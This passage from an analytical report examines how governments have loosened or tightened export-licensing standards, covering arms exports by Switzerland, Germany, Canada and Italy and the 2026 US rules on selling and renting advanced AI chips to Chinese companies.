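where T is 0 before a chosen date and 1 after it. A positive g would mean that exporters discriminated less against abusive governments in the later years. Even that would not isolate officials' decisions, because delivery figures omit applications that governments refused and orders that buyers never placed.

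The same distinction applies to case studies. *Normative power and organized hypocrisy* (Hansen and Marsh, 2014) examines why EU states exported considerable amounts of military equipment to Libya before its 2011 civil war, in which Muammar Gaddafi's forces used European-made arms. Those exports suggest that governments read the criteria generously, but not that they had once read them more strictly. A 2025 history from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that American governments have subordinated human rights to strategic aims since the Cold War, despite laws from the 1970s that bar security assistance to abusers. If so, the American reading was already lenient and had little room to narrow.

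Hansen (2016) examines the wording of the EU criteria rather than the pattern of exports. Reformers often propose clearer language to improve compliance, but she argues that they pay little attention to what caused the ambiguity. If governments left a test vague because they disagreed about whom to arm, a clearer text would not remove the disagreement. They might refuse to adopt it, or find another word to read narrowly. Hansen returned to this theme in *Exploiting and constructing legal ambiguity* (2022), a study of British exports to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen.

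### Switzerland's exception clause

Swiss law used to rely less on officials' judgement than the EU criteria do. According to Reuters' *Swiss parliament votes to relax restrictions on arms exports* (2025), Switzerland did not allow arms exports to a country involved in an internal or international conflict, or to one that seriously violated human rights. It is not always obvious whether a country is at war, but deciding that takes less judgement than deciding whether a risk is clear.

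Campaigners had earlier collected signatures for a popular initiative against arms exports to countries in civil war. The government offered a counter-proposal containing Article 22b, which would have let it depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances. Parliament deleted that article, and opponents of the later changes say the deletion was decisive in getting the campaigners to withdraw their initiative, Swissinfo reports. Two years later parliament moved to restore the article.

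The Swiss government had proposed only a time-limited power to depart from the criteria, but parliament "went even further", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament agrees to ease war materiel exports and re-exports*. Under the law of 19 December 2025, Switzerland may supply a listed partner state even if that state is involved in an armed conflict. Left-wing parties and non-governmental organisations forced a referendum, and on 29 November 2026 voters approved the law with 54.3% of the vote on a 48% turnout, according to The Straits Times' *Neutral Switzerland narrowly backs easing arms export rules*.

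The list of partner countries grew between the parliamentary vote and the referendum. Reuters counted 25 eligible countries when parliament agreed the text. A Swiss government notice then announced the addition of Iceland and ten EU members, which accounts for the 36 countries in reports of the referendum. The government added them by changing annexes to an ordinance. Even when a rule relies on a list of countries, the body that maintains the list can change how many exports the rule covers.

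Switzerland will generally stop requiring partner states to promise that they won't pass on Swiss weapons. The government may still demand the promise in particular cases, according to Fakti's *Switzerland approves freer arms exports*, and it may block deliveries that conflict with neutrality or with foreign and security policy. Direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said the government would apply the changes "with restraint". For the 36 partners, a judgement about Swiss interests has therefore replaced the bar on exports to countries at war, and a later government could exercise less restraint without changing the rules.

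This is narrowing by amendment, which is easy to identify because parliament and the voters approved it in public. Press summaries of the change can still mislead. Reuters describes the old law as excluding countries that "seriously" violate human rights, while Swissinfo describes the new one as excluding those that do so "systematically and seriously". The new threshold appears to be higher, though one of the reports may have shortened the legal phrase.

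### Germany's restriction and its removal

Germany's arms export guidelines were adopted in 2000 and were still in force in 2026. dpa-AFX's *Auch während Kriegs Rüstungsexporte nach Israel genehmigt* reports that they generally forbid deliveries to war and crisis zones, but that governments have treated Israel as a special case because of the Holocaust. On 8 August 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz ordered officials to stop approving military goods for Israel that could be used in Gaza. He gave a political reason, that solidarity did not mean supporting every Israeli decision with weapons, rather than a finding that the risk had become clear.

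The government lifted the restriction on 24 November, weeks after a ceasefire began. Ministers had announced the decision a week earlier, as *German government lifts military equipment export restrictions on Israel* (Blackburn, 2025) reported. Figures in *Rüstungsexporte nach Israel 2026* (dpa-AFX and Berliner Zeitung, 2026) show that approvals rose sharply after the restriction ended. The monthly averages below are approximate, and the period after that overlaps with the first quarter of 2026.

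| Period | Approved exports to Israel | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to early May 2025 | Almost €500 million | €26 million |
| During the restriction | €10.4 million | €3 million |
| First four months after it | €167 million | €40 million |
| January to March 2026 | €63.6 million | €21 million |
| April to June 2026 | €735.8 million | €245 million |
| July to September 2026 | €103.8 million | €35 million |

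Only about €64 million of the €167 million can date from the first three months of 2026, so roughly €100 million must date from the last five weeks of 2025. That pattern fits a backlog of applications that officials cleared once they were free to do so, so the €40 million average may not mean that they became more lenient than they had been before the restriction. According to Newsday, a government spokesman declined to say whether Israel had requested equipment during the restriction or whether Germany had held anything back. A submarine project accounts for much of the jump in the second quarter.

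The choice of dates affects how strict the restriction looks. DW reported that Germany approved nothing for Israel in the first five weeks of the restriction. It therefore approved the whole €10.4 million in the remaining two and a half months, while the order still applied. Officials may have needed time to work out which goods could not be used in Gaza.

In the four weeks after Israel and the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, German officials approved €6.6 million of exports to Israel, about a third of that quarter's monthly average. They may have become more cautious without announcing it, but four weeks is too short to rule out chance.

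We can learn more about the November decision by comparing governments than from the totals. After the same ceasefire, Germany returned to deciding case by case, while Britain and Canada kept their restrictions on goods for use in Gaza. All three governments were assessing the same Israeli record during the war, so German ministers must have given more weight than the others did to either the ceasefire or other interests. Amnesty International USA argues that governments still supplying Israel are breaching their duty to prevent genocide, which would make the ceasefire a poor reason to resume.

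### Canada's readings since 2019

Canada joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019 and required officials to refuse exports where there is a substantial risk of serious harm. According to PBI Canada's *Human rights defenders and the Global Affairs Canada 2025 annual report* (2026), officials reviewed exports to Saudi Arabia in September 2019 and reported "no credible evidence" linking Canadian equipment to Saudi violations. Amnesty International and Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, published a 50-page rebuttal in 2021.

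The legal test concerns future risk, but the finding covers only past use. An army can pose a substantial risk of misusing its next armoured vehicles even if nobody has traced earlier ones to an atrocity. Officials who treated the lack of evidence as decisive would therefore be reading the test narrowly. But the duty to refuse was new in 2019, so they had no earlier reading of it to narrow.

In 2021, Global Affairs Canada told MPs that a risk was usually substantial if harm was more likely than not. Its *Annual Report on Strategic Goods and Technologies* for 2025 instead requires "a direct and foreseeable risk" from the specific item. "Foreseeable" sounds easier to meet than "more likely than not", but "direct" could exclude a radio that helps an army find its targets, because other people and weapons come between the radio and the harm. Whether the new definition is narrower overall depends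 on how officials apply it to such items.

Canadian exports to Saudi Arabia fell from C$1.3 billion in 2024 to about C$404 million in 2025. These figures are for shipments, many of which may have left under permits issued in earlier years, so the fall doesn't show that officials had become stricter.

Canada's treatment of Israel was at first a clearer case of widening. Since 8 January 2024 the government has approved no new permits for military goods that could be used in Gaza, and it has suspended a limited number of existing ones. Anita Anand, the foreign minister, called this "a hard line" in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Minister Anand on flawed report released earlier this week* (2025). Ministers first said the ban covered all lethal arms, but later said Israel could still buy arms to defend civilians, according to Global News' *MPs reject bill to close arms export loophole despite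 some Liberal support*. The later version is narrower, and it is harder to apply when the same army defends towns and fights in Gaza.

The Maple's *Canada exported $14.6 million of military goods to Israel in 2025* reports that exporters used 50 permits to send those goods, valued in Canadian dollars. The exports are compatible with the official policy because the restriction depends on where Israel could use the goods. As in Britain, the public has to trust officials' classification of each item.

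A much larger exception covers exports to the United States. Under a defence production agreement, most Canadian military goods can go there without the detailed review that other destinations require, and American buyers can send them on to other countries. Officials therefore seldom apply the "substantial risk" test to these goods, however they interpret it. Jenny Kwan, an opposition MP, introduced a bill to close this route, but MPs defeated it by 295 votes to 22 in March 2026. Anand said the bill would "decimate Canada's defence industry" and weaken Canada's role in NATO. Two former ministers, Lloyd Axworthy and Allan Rock, replied that no alliance exempts Canada from its treaty duties, according to Narcity's *Former Liberal ministers call for arms oversight*.

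### Italy and Hacking Team

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold governments spyware that gave access to everything stored on a device and could control its webcam. The company held a general export licence covering 46 countries, so it did not need to ask the authorities about each sale.

At the end of March 2016, the Italian economic development ministry revoked Hacking Team's general licence, two years before it was due to expire. The authorities said the licence was no longer in the public interest, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*. Hacking Team could still export, but had to apply for an individual licence for every sale outside the EU. The company confirmed the change to Motherboard, which reported it in *Hacking Team has lost its license to export spyware*.

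The Italian authorities already had evidence of misuse. In March 2014 Privacy International, a British campaign group, had written to them about the spyware, citing research by Citizen Lab, a Canadian laboratory that studies digital surveillance, indicating that governments in Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using it. Hackers later leaked the company's internal files. Early in 2016 Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, was tortured and killed in Egypt, and relations between Italy and Egypt deteriorated. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* connects the case to the scrutiny of Egypt's human rights record.

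An Italian undersecretary, Ivan Scalfarotto, attributed the revocation to changing political conditions in some destination countries, according to the news report *Hacking Team* (2016). His explanation fits Egypt better than Sudan or Saudi Arabia, where the warnings were already two years old. Officials may have responded differently to the same evidence once ignoring it caused diplomatic problems. If so, they widened their reading of the risk standard, although the revocation required them only to examine each sale, not to refuse any.

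### What explains the shifts

Industrial interest is easiest to see in Switzerland. Brigitte Haeberli-Koller, a centrist lawmaker, told parliament that because of the strict Swiss law "our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us", as Revill reported for Reuters. European buyers worried that Switzerland would stop them from passing on equipment or withhold spare parts in a crisis. Swiss arms exports fell in 2023 and 2024 but rose by 43% to 948.2 million francs in 2025, before the new law took effect, so the old rules evidently did not prevent a strong year. Arms companies always want more sales, so their interests can't explain why governments sometimes become stricter.

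Alliances better explain who benefits when governments loosen a rule. Perkins and Neumayer found that allies of three of the four exporters were more likely to qualify for arms. Swiss law favours a list of partners, and Canada exempts its closest ally from most reviews. EU rearmament may strengthen this effect. Maletta (2025) describes European Commission measures that promote joint arms production and call for member states to align their export policies more closely. A government that produces weapons jointly has to consider its partner's customers as well as its own. Yet Germany and Canada both restricted exports to Israel, which they regard as a friend, so friendly relations do not rule out a wider reading of the risk standard.

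Secrecy allows a quiet shift, but governments also make changes openly. The Swiss changed their law in a referendum, and Merz announced both his restriction and its removal. Secrecy matters more for what outsiders can count. Ministers have reason to publicise a new restriction when voters are angry about a war, and less reason to publicise a more lenient decision about a radar part, so public records probably understate narrowing. Campaigners and academics create the opposite bias, because they look for leniency and write about it when they find it.

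There is little evidence that past licensing decisions constrain later ones. Officials who licensed an item last year may find it awkward to refuse the same buyer now, since they would have to explain what had changed. But the Swiss parliament reversed its decision on Article 22b after two years, even though campaigners had reportedly given up their initiative because of that decision. Canada's restriction on exports to Israel has lasted much longer, which suggests that a precedent for refusal can hold as well as one for approval.

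New facts explain the timing of most shifts. *Arms supplies to Ukraine* (Sabatino, 2024) describes how EU states moved from caution to supplying heavy weapons after Russia's invasion in 2022. The Swiss defence minister, Martin Pfister, called the war in Ukraine "a turning point", according to Swissinfo. But governments choose how quickly to respond. Germany responded more slowly to bad news about a buyer than to good news, imposing its restriction after 22 months of war in Gaza and lifting it after only weeks of ceasefire. Italy acted two years after Privacy International's warning. Not every government follows Germany's pattern, since Canada restricted exports after three months and kept the restriction after the ceasefire.

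### Counting the cases

Outside Britain, these records contain eight shifts whose direction is reasonably clear.

| Shift | Direction | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy revokes Hacking Team's general licence, 2016 | Wider | Procedure for one company |
| Swiss parliament deletes Article 22b | Wider | Text |
| EU states arm Ukraine, from 2022 | Narrower | Decisions |
| Canada restricts exports to Israel, January 2024 | Wider | Decisions |
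| Canada allows Israel arms to defend civilians | Narrower | Stated policy |
| Germany restricts exports to Israel, August 2025 | Wider | Decisions |
| Germany lifts the restriction, November 2025 | Narrower | Decisions |
| Switzerland eases exports to partners, 2025–26 | Narrower | Text |

Four shifts are wider and four are narrower. Some of these cases only loosely count as shifts. The Swiss deletion only denied the government an exception it had asked for, and arming a country under invasion may be a response to new facts under an unchanged reading. But reclassifying one or two cases would not establish a tendency. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, six or more of the eight would be narrower about 14% of the time by chance. The probability falls below 5% only for seven or more, and even that result would be weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because the cases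 are neither independent of one another nor a random sample.

The cases therefore do not establish a general tendency to narrow, but they are evidence that governments often relax their criteria for partners whose security they want to support. All four of the narrower shifts fit this pattern. The wider shifts mostly followed a public scandal or a war that voters were watching. For a buyer that is neither an ally nor in the news, a government might announce no change, and only the confidential files could show whether officials still read the criteria as they did ten years ago.

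## How the United States changed its review policy for AI chips

Outsiders usually have to infer from individual decisions how strictly a government applies its licensing tests. The United States publishes part of this information as licence review policies in its export regulations. These policies cover many classes of controlled exports and set whether officials should lean towards approval or refusal. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, loosened the policy for selling advanced AI chips to China. Ten months later it restricted the rental of such chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries.

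### How a review policy works

In the United States, the Commerce Control List and rules about destinations, users and uses determine whether an export needs a licence. A separate review policy sets the starting point for officials judging the application. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find good reason not to, and a presumption of denial is the reverse. Case-by-case review has no stated presumption.

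BIS can make a chip much easier or harder to export without changing the control list. In October 2023, it applied two review policies to the same chips. Exporters needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip to either Saudi Arabia or China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a legal summary. But officials would presume approval for most Saudi buyers and denial for Chinese ones.

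A presumption matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose officials are 60% sure that a buyer will keep its chips away from the army. Under a presumption of denial, they might need to be 90% sure to approve, so they would refuse. Under a presumption of approval, they might refuse only if they were less than 20% sure, so they would approve. These figures are invented, but a presumption of denial does make refusal more likely on the same evidence. Unlike the EU, British and Canadian tests, a presumption specifies what to do when evidence is missing. Case-by-case review removes that instruction, so two officials who are both 60% sure could decide differently and both be following the policy.

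A review policy affects who applies, so the policy alone doesn't show how many licences officials grant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which loosened restrictions on chip sales in January, forecasts about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial. Suppose exporters submitted only their ten strongest applications under the old policy and officials approved eight. If exporters then submit 110 under the new policy and officials approve 66, the approval rate falls from 80% to 60% while the number of licences rises more than eightfold. A high approval rate under a restrictive policy may mean that officials are ignoring the presumption of denial, or only that exporters with weak cases aren't applying.

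These policies are mainly about American national security, so they bear on human rights criteria only by analogy. Officials applying a repression test judge the danger to people in the buyer's country, while those applying a national security test judge the danger to their own country, which may reasonably accept some risk in return for a technological lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can treat the strength of American chip companies as part of national security, but approving riot equipment because the sale would help domestic industry would ignore the repression test. The two subjects overlap a little, since BIS (2023) included degrading the ability to violate human rights among the aims of an October 2023 rule on chipmaking equipment. The analogy is closest on procedure, such as who has to produce evidence and what happens if they can't.

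### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS released its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. The controls also covered chipmaking equipment and were meant to limit China's military and surveillance capabilities, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022).

The October 2023 rules kept the China-wide licence requirement but changed how BIS identified restricted chips. BIS stopped using interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. It added a performance density threshold to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one. Both measures are fixed rules, and the change shows that fixed rules also need revision once companies learn to design around them.

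From November 2023, BIS also required a licence to supply these chips to any company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, even if the company would use the chips elsewhere. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Companies were then unsure how much of the rule's guidance still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar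 chips to China, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

### The January 2026 loosening

BIS put the announcement into effect on 15 January 2026. It amended its rules on review policy, end uses and application paperwork, but not the Commerce Control List, so the H200 stayed on the list and exporters still needed a licence to send one to China. But officials would now review qualifying applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

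To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is found by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so

TPP ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

or about three-quarters of the limit. Memory bandwidth measures how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory, which often limits how quickly it can run a large AI model. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify.

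BIS says in its summary of the rule that chips must also have been commercially available in the United States when the rule was published. The amended regulation doesn't include that condition. If the condition doesn't apply, a company could design a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 and ask for case-by-case review, as long as it also sold the chip to American customers.

The exporter must certify several other things and supply evidence for some of them:

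- The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Exports of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of shipments to customers for use in the United States.
- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes, and no such user will get remote access to them.
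- The receiving facility has physical security and checks its customers. The exporter must describe both, and list any intended remote users from China or seven other named countries.
- A facility that rents out the chips will not pass model weights trained on them to users whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS authorises it.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' specifications.

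Without these certifications, or a commitment to submit them before export, the presumption of denial still applies.

BIS calculates the 50% cap from a chip's U.S. shipments between its first commercial shipment there and the date of the application. The explanatory part of the rule describes the cap in terms of products shipped, but the regulation counts total TPP. The result is the same for a single model. If a company has shipped 400,000 of a chip to American customers, the cap for China and Macau is 200,000, and another 100,000 American sales would raise it by 50,000. A chip made only for the Chinese market would have a cap of zero because it would have no American sales.

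The cap restricts how much computing power China gets relative to the United States, regardless of how any particular buyer uses it. It doesn't fully limit even the quantity, because it leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or obtain illegally. The supply conditions have even less to do with misuse. A Chinese hospital that nobody suspected of anything could fail to qualify because American companies were waiting for chips.

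The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from other countries, so an exporter has to bring foreign-made chips into the United States first to qualify for the new policy. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a presidential proclamation of 14 January that imposed a 25% duty on many imports of such chips. Chips that enter for testing on their way to China would presumably incur it. The US government would then collect revenue from the sales it licensed, which would give it a reason unrelated to the buyer to approve them.

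BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want the chips for use outside the listed countries. A Chinese company applying for H200s would therefore face that presumption for its data centre in Kuala Lumpur but not for its data centre in Shanghai. BIS did not explain this difference in the rule. It may have wanted to keep Chinese purchases where it could count them against the cap.

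Most of these conditions are fixed rules or close to them, but they determine only which applications get the more favourable review. BIS and the other reviewing agencies then decide "on a case-by-case basis" using the information supplied. They have published no list of reasons for refusing an application that meets every condition, so a refused exporter might have no failed condition to correct. BIS may also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason", and exporters who use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they name another.

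### Reasons for and against selling the chips

BIS presents the change as a way to preserve American leadership in AI. It says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The reasoning is presumably that the sales fund research at American chip companies and keep Chinese developers using American products instead of helping Chinese suppliers improve theirs.

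The loosening is a narrowing in the sense used for the British criteria, because the same application for the same buyer now has a better chance of approval. But BIS may care about the risk as much as it did before. If the danger depends on how far Chinese companies can catch up, a chip becomes less dangerous as better ones come out. An official applying the same standard could therefore refuse the H200 when it was the best chip available and license it two years later. This is a plausible account of BIS's thinking, since BIS cites the American lead in its reasons, but the agency doesn't specify how large the lead must be for a sale to be safe.

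When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on renting chips in November, it provided much of the case against the sales. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warned that advanced computing power could be used to train and run models that support military and intelligence work, including more effective weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage. An H200 chip can contribute equally to this work whether it is in Shanghai or Kuala Lumpur.

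For the January certifications, the exporter has to get much of its information from the Chinese facility that wants the chips. This weakens any argument by BIS that the certifications exclude military users, whereas the rental market previously had no comparable check. A laboratory can confirm a chip's performance before it leaves the United States, but it can't confirm who will log in to the finished data centre. The undertaking on model weights is even harder to police, because anyone with a copy of the weights can pass it on without moving a chip. BIS can verify the conditions on product and quantity best and those on misuse least.

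### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to use it over the internet. After the United States restricted chip exports to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this largely to data centres that rented computing power to customers in China. Some chips were probably also smuggled into China, but renting appeared to be legal, so companies had less reason to smuggle.

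The rule BIS issued in response took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another listed country. The requirement can also arise later. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and then rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the centre itself needs a licence. Data centres that provided this much computing power before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

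BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user, saying that these do not pose the same threat. A Chinese shopping company could rent 10,000 chips to rank its products, subject to a reporting requirement. The exemption depends on how the customer uses the chips, but the same hardware can usually train other models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the tools must be designed and used exclusively for recommendations, so one other project on the same chips could end the exemption.

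The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion, which it calls "higher-than-normal" in the summary and "unacceptable" in the background section. These are different standards, since a country could have a higher risk than most and still be an acceptable destination. The difference matters because the commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. As with Switzerland's list of partner countries, exporters face a fixed rule whose coverage depends on officials' judgement.

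Together, the two rules treat the same chip differently depending on who owns it and where it is. The table shows how they apply to a Chinese company that wants to use H200s. The policies on buying come from the January rule, and the policies on renting come from the November rule.

| How the company gets access | How officials review it |
|---|---|
| Buys chips shipped from the United States to its data centre in China | Case by case, if the exporter makes the certifications |
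| Buys chips shipped to China from another country | Presumption of denial |
| Buys chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Rents more than 12 million TPP from a Malaysian operator | Case by case |
| Rents less than that from a Malaysian operator | The new rental control requires no licence, though shipping the chips to Malaysia may require one |

The company therefore has a better chance of renting a large number of chips in Malaysia than of buying them for its own building next door. This makes some sense because an independent operator can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. But the operator also depends on that customer for income, and the published policy doesn't specify how much weight officials should give to its independence.

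### What 12 million TPP amounts to

At 15,800 TPP a chip, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate from TechCrunch of about 750 H100s or H200s. For chips just below the January limit of 21,000 TPP, the threshold would be about 570. As chips become more powerful, fewer are needed to reach the threshold, so it covers smaller clusters even if BIS never amends it.

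TPP measures how fast the chips can work, not how much work they do. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one who rents 800 for a week exceeds it. Yet the first customer gets about 46 times as much computing:

(700 × 365) ÷ (800 × 7) ≈ 46.

Capacity is a convenient test because an operator can measure it before signing a contract. It is a less accurate test of what someone could train, since a smaller cluster can do as much computing as a larger one by running longer.

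BIS counts computing power across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources or workloads as one system, because operators might divide the chips between buildings. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to a Chinese company exceed the threshold together. If two unconnected operators each rented the company 400, neither would exceed the threshold on these figures. The company would find it harder to train one large model across both sets of chips, but it could use them for separate projects.

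The explanatory text also leaves unclear whether BIS would add together the computing power provided to different customers. In one place it refers to power for "an entity" from a listed country, and in another to power for "companies". A data centre that rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms provides 15.8 million TPP in total, which is above the threshold, but no single firm's share comes near it. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of aggregation to be important subjects in the public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

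### When an exporter is taken to know

The exporter's duty depends on "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a data centre's customers come from the listed countries. They need to know who owns and controls those customers, as well as the names on the contracts. The restriction also covers customers elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company, so an exporter may have to find out whom the data centre's customers are working for.

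According to Holland & Knight, the exporter is presumed to know that the sale falls under the control if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is slightly less strict, describing this as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Jones Day also treats it as a warning sign. The difference could matter if the exporter had other good evidence. For example, if a data centre refused to share its customer list but public contracts showed that a Brazilian bank had leased the whole building, the exporter could argue that the contracts resolved the red flag. A strict presumption might still require the exporter to apply for a licence.

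On either account, a data centre's failure to name its customers counts against the sale, so the American rule gives it a reason to disclose them. Under the EU's catch-all control for unlisted surveillance technology, by contrast, an exporter that only suspects misuse has no duty to notify the authorities.

The disadvantage is that innocent customers may have good reasons for secrecy. A data centre with no Chinese business might have promised confidentiality to hospitals or banks, and its supplier would then have to apply for a licence or persuade the centre to renegotiate its contracts. Such cases could increase the number of applications.

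A separate part of the November rule similarly requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips if the designer is not on an approved or authorised list. BIS kept this presumption but reduced the ways to overcome it. Designers in some countries, notably Israel, can no longer qualify as authorised, so Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those without prior approval. A government can therefore make a presumption stricter by accepting fewer kinds of evidence against it, without changing the default outcome.

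### Whether BIS had always restricted renting

In November BIS wrote a new control and also announced how it interprets an older one. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in a listed country. In the explanatory text of the new rule, BIS says this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to cases where such an entity receives the chips. BIS reads it as also applying where the entity is the buyer behind the transaction or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that have broken the requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily.

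Many companies had understood the law differently. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers to control such services. National Law Review describes the November position as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable".

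BIS's position is easier to defend than this history suggests, because the old guidance was about data centres renting out computing power, while the 2023 requirement is about suppliers shipping chips to those centres. If a supplier knew that a Malaysian centre was being built mainly for one Chinese company, the shipment could plausibly count as being "for" that company, even if the regulations did not cover the later rental.

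That argument doesn't explain the 50% figure, which a supplier could hardly have worked out from the words "for an entity", or why companies had to wait three years to learn of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) had traced the headquarters requirement back to November 2023. It confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply Chinese companies located abroad, which is clear from the words "headquartered in". It is much less obvious from the wording that remote use of more than half a data centre's computing power also counts.

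The older requirement, as BIS now reads it, and the new control also apply to different data centres. If a centre with 1,000 H100s rented 600 of them to a Chinese company, that would be 60% of its capacity but only about 9.5 million TPP, so only the older requirement would apply. If a centre with 100,000 H100s rented 5,000 to Chinese customers, that would be 5% of its capacity but 79 million TPP, so only the new control would apply. In 2024, a supplier to the smaller centre might therefore have broken the law without suspecting it, while a supplier to the larger one would not have, even though that centre's Chinese customers had over eight times as many chips.

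If companies could have shipped chips for majority Chinese use before November without BIS objecting, and now could not, BIS has widened its reading of the text in practice, even though it insists that nothing has changed. That position lets BIS pursue old shipments as well as new ones, so a company that followed its earlier apparent position may now have to decide whether to report itself. British ministers had less to gain from denying that they had changed their policy on Israel, because refusing a licence affects only future exports.

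### Reasons for and against the tightening

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that the new control closes a gap, since it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company from buying a chip but let it rent the same chip across the border. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule brings protections for remote access closer to those for physical shipments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

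This argument was stronger before January. BIS now considers licences to sell H200s directly to China, so the rental control no longer only supports a presumption of denial on direct sales. The control still has a purpose, because the January conditions let officials learn about the buyer and limit the quantity, and unlicensed renting would bypass both checks. It also covers chips too powerful for the January policy, and letting Chinese companies rent those freely would make the performance limits largely pointless.

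The critics' objections are mostly about compliance and legal authority. Holland & Knight describes a significant new compliance burden across the industry, from chip designers to cloud providers. WilmerHale argues that BIS appears to be extending its authority from the export of chips to a service that foreign companies provide with them. Neither objection shows that renting is harmless, so a government could accept both and conclude that it should pass a clearer law.

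Another possible explanation for the rule is public pressure. Days before it appeared, a scandal drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing on Nvidia chips. Britain, Germany and Italy also became stricter when their exports attracted public criticism. But lawyers had been expecting a rule on remote access for some time, so the scandal may have affected its timing more than its content.

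BIS also says in its press release that it did not write the rule, and attributes both the text and the order to produce it to the National Security Council and the Treasury. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes BIS's unusual statement as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

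That disagreement could continue in the licensing decisions. In its account of the new control, BIS says it will review applications case by case but does not name the factors it will consider. The published policy would therefore allow officials to approve or refuse nearly every application from a Malaysian data centre, depending on whether they think the rule goes too far or is too weak.

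## What courts and parliaments can hold a government to

Officials who are free to approve or refuse an application can still decide it unlawfully. If an exporter or campaign group challenges the decision, a court may examine whether officials followed the required procedure, whether they decided rationally, or whether the decision was right.

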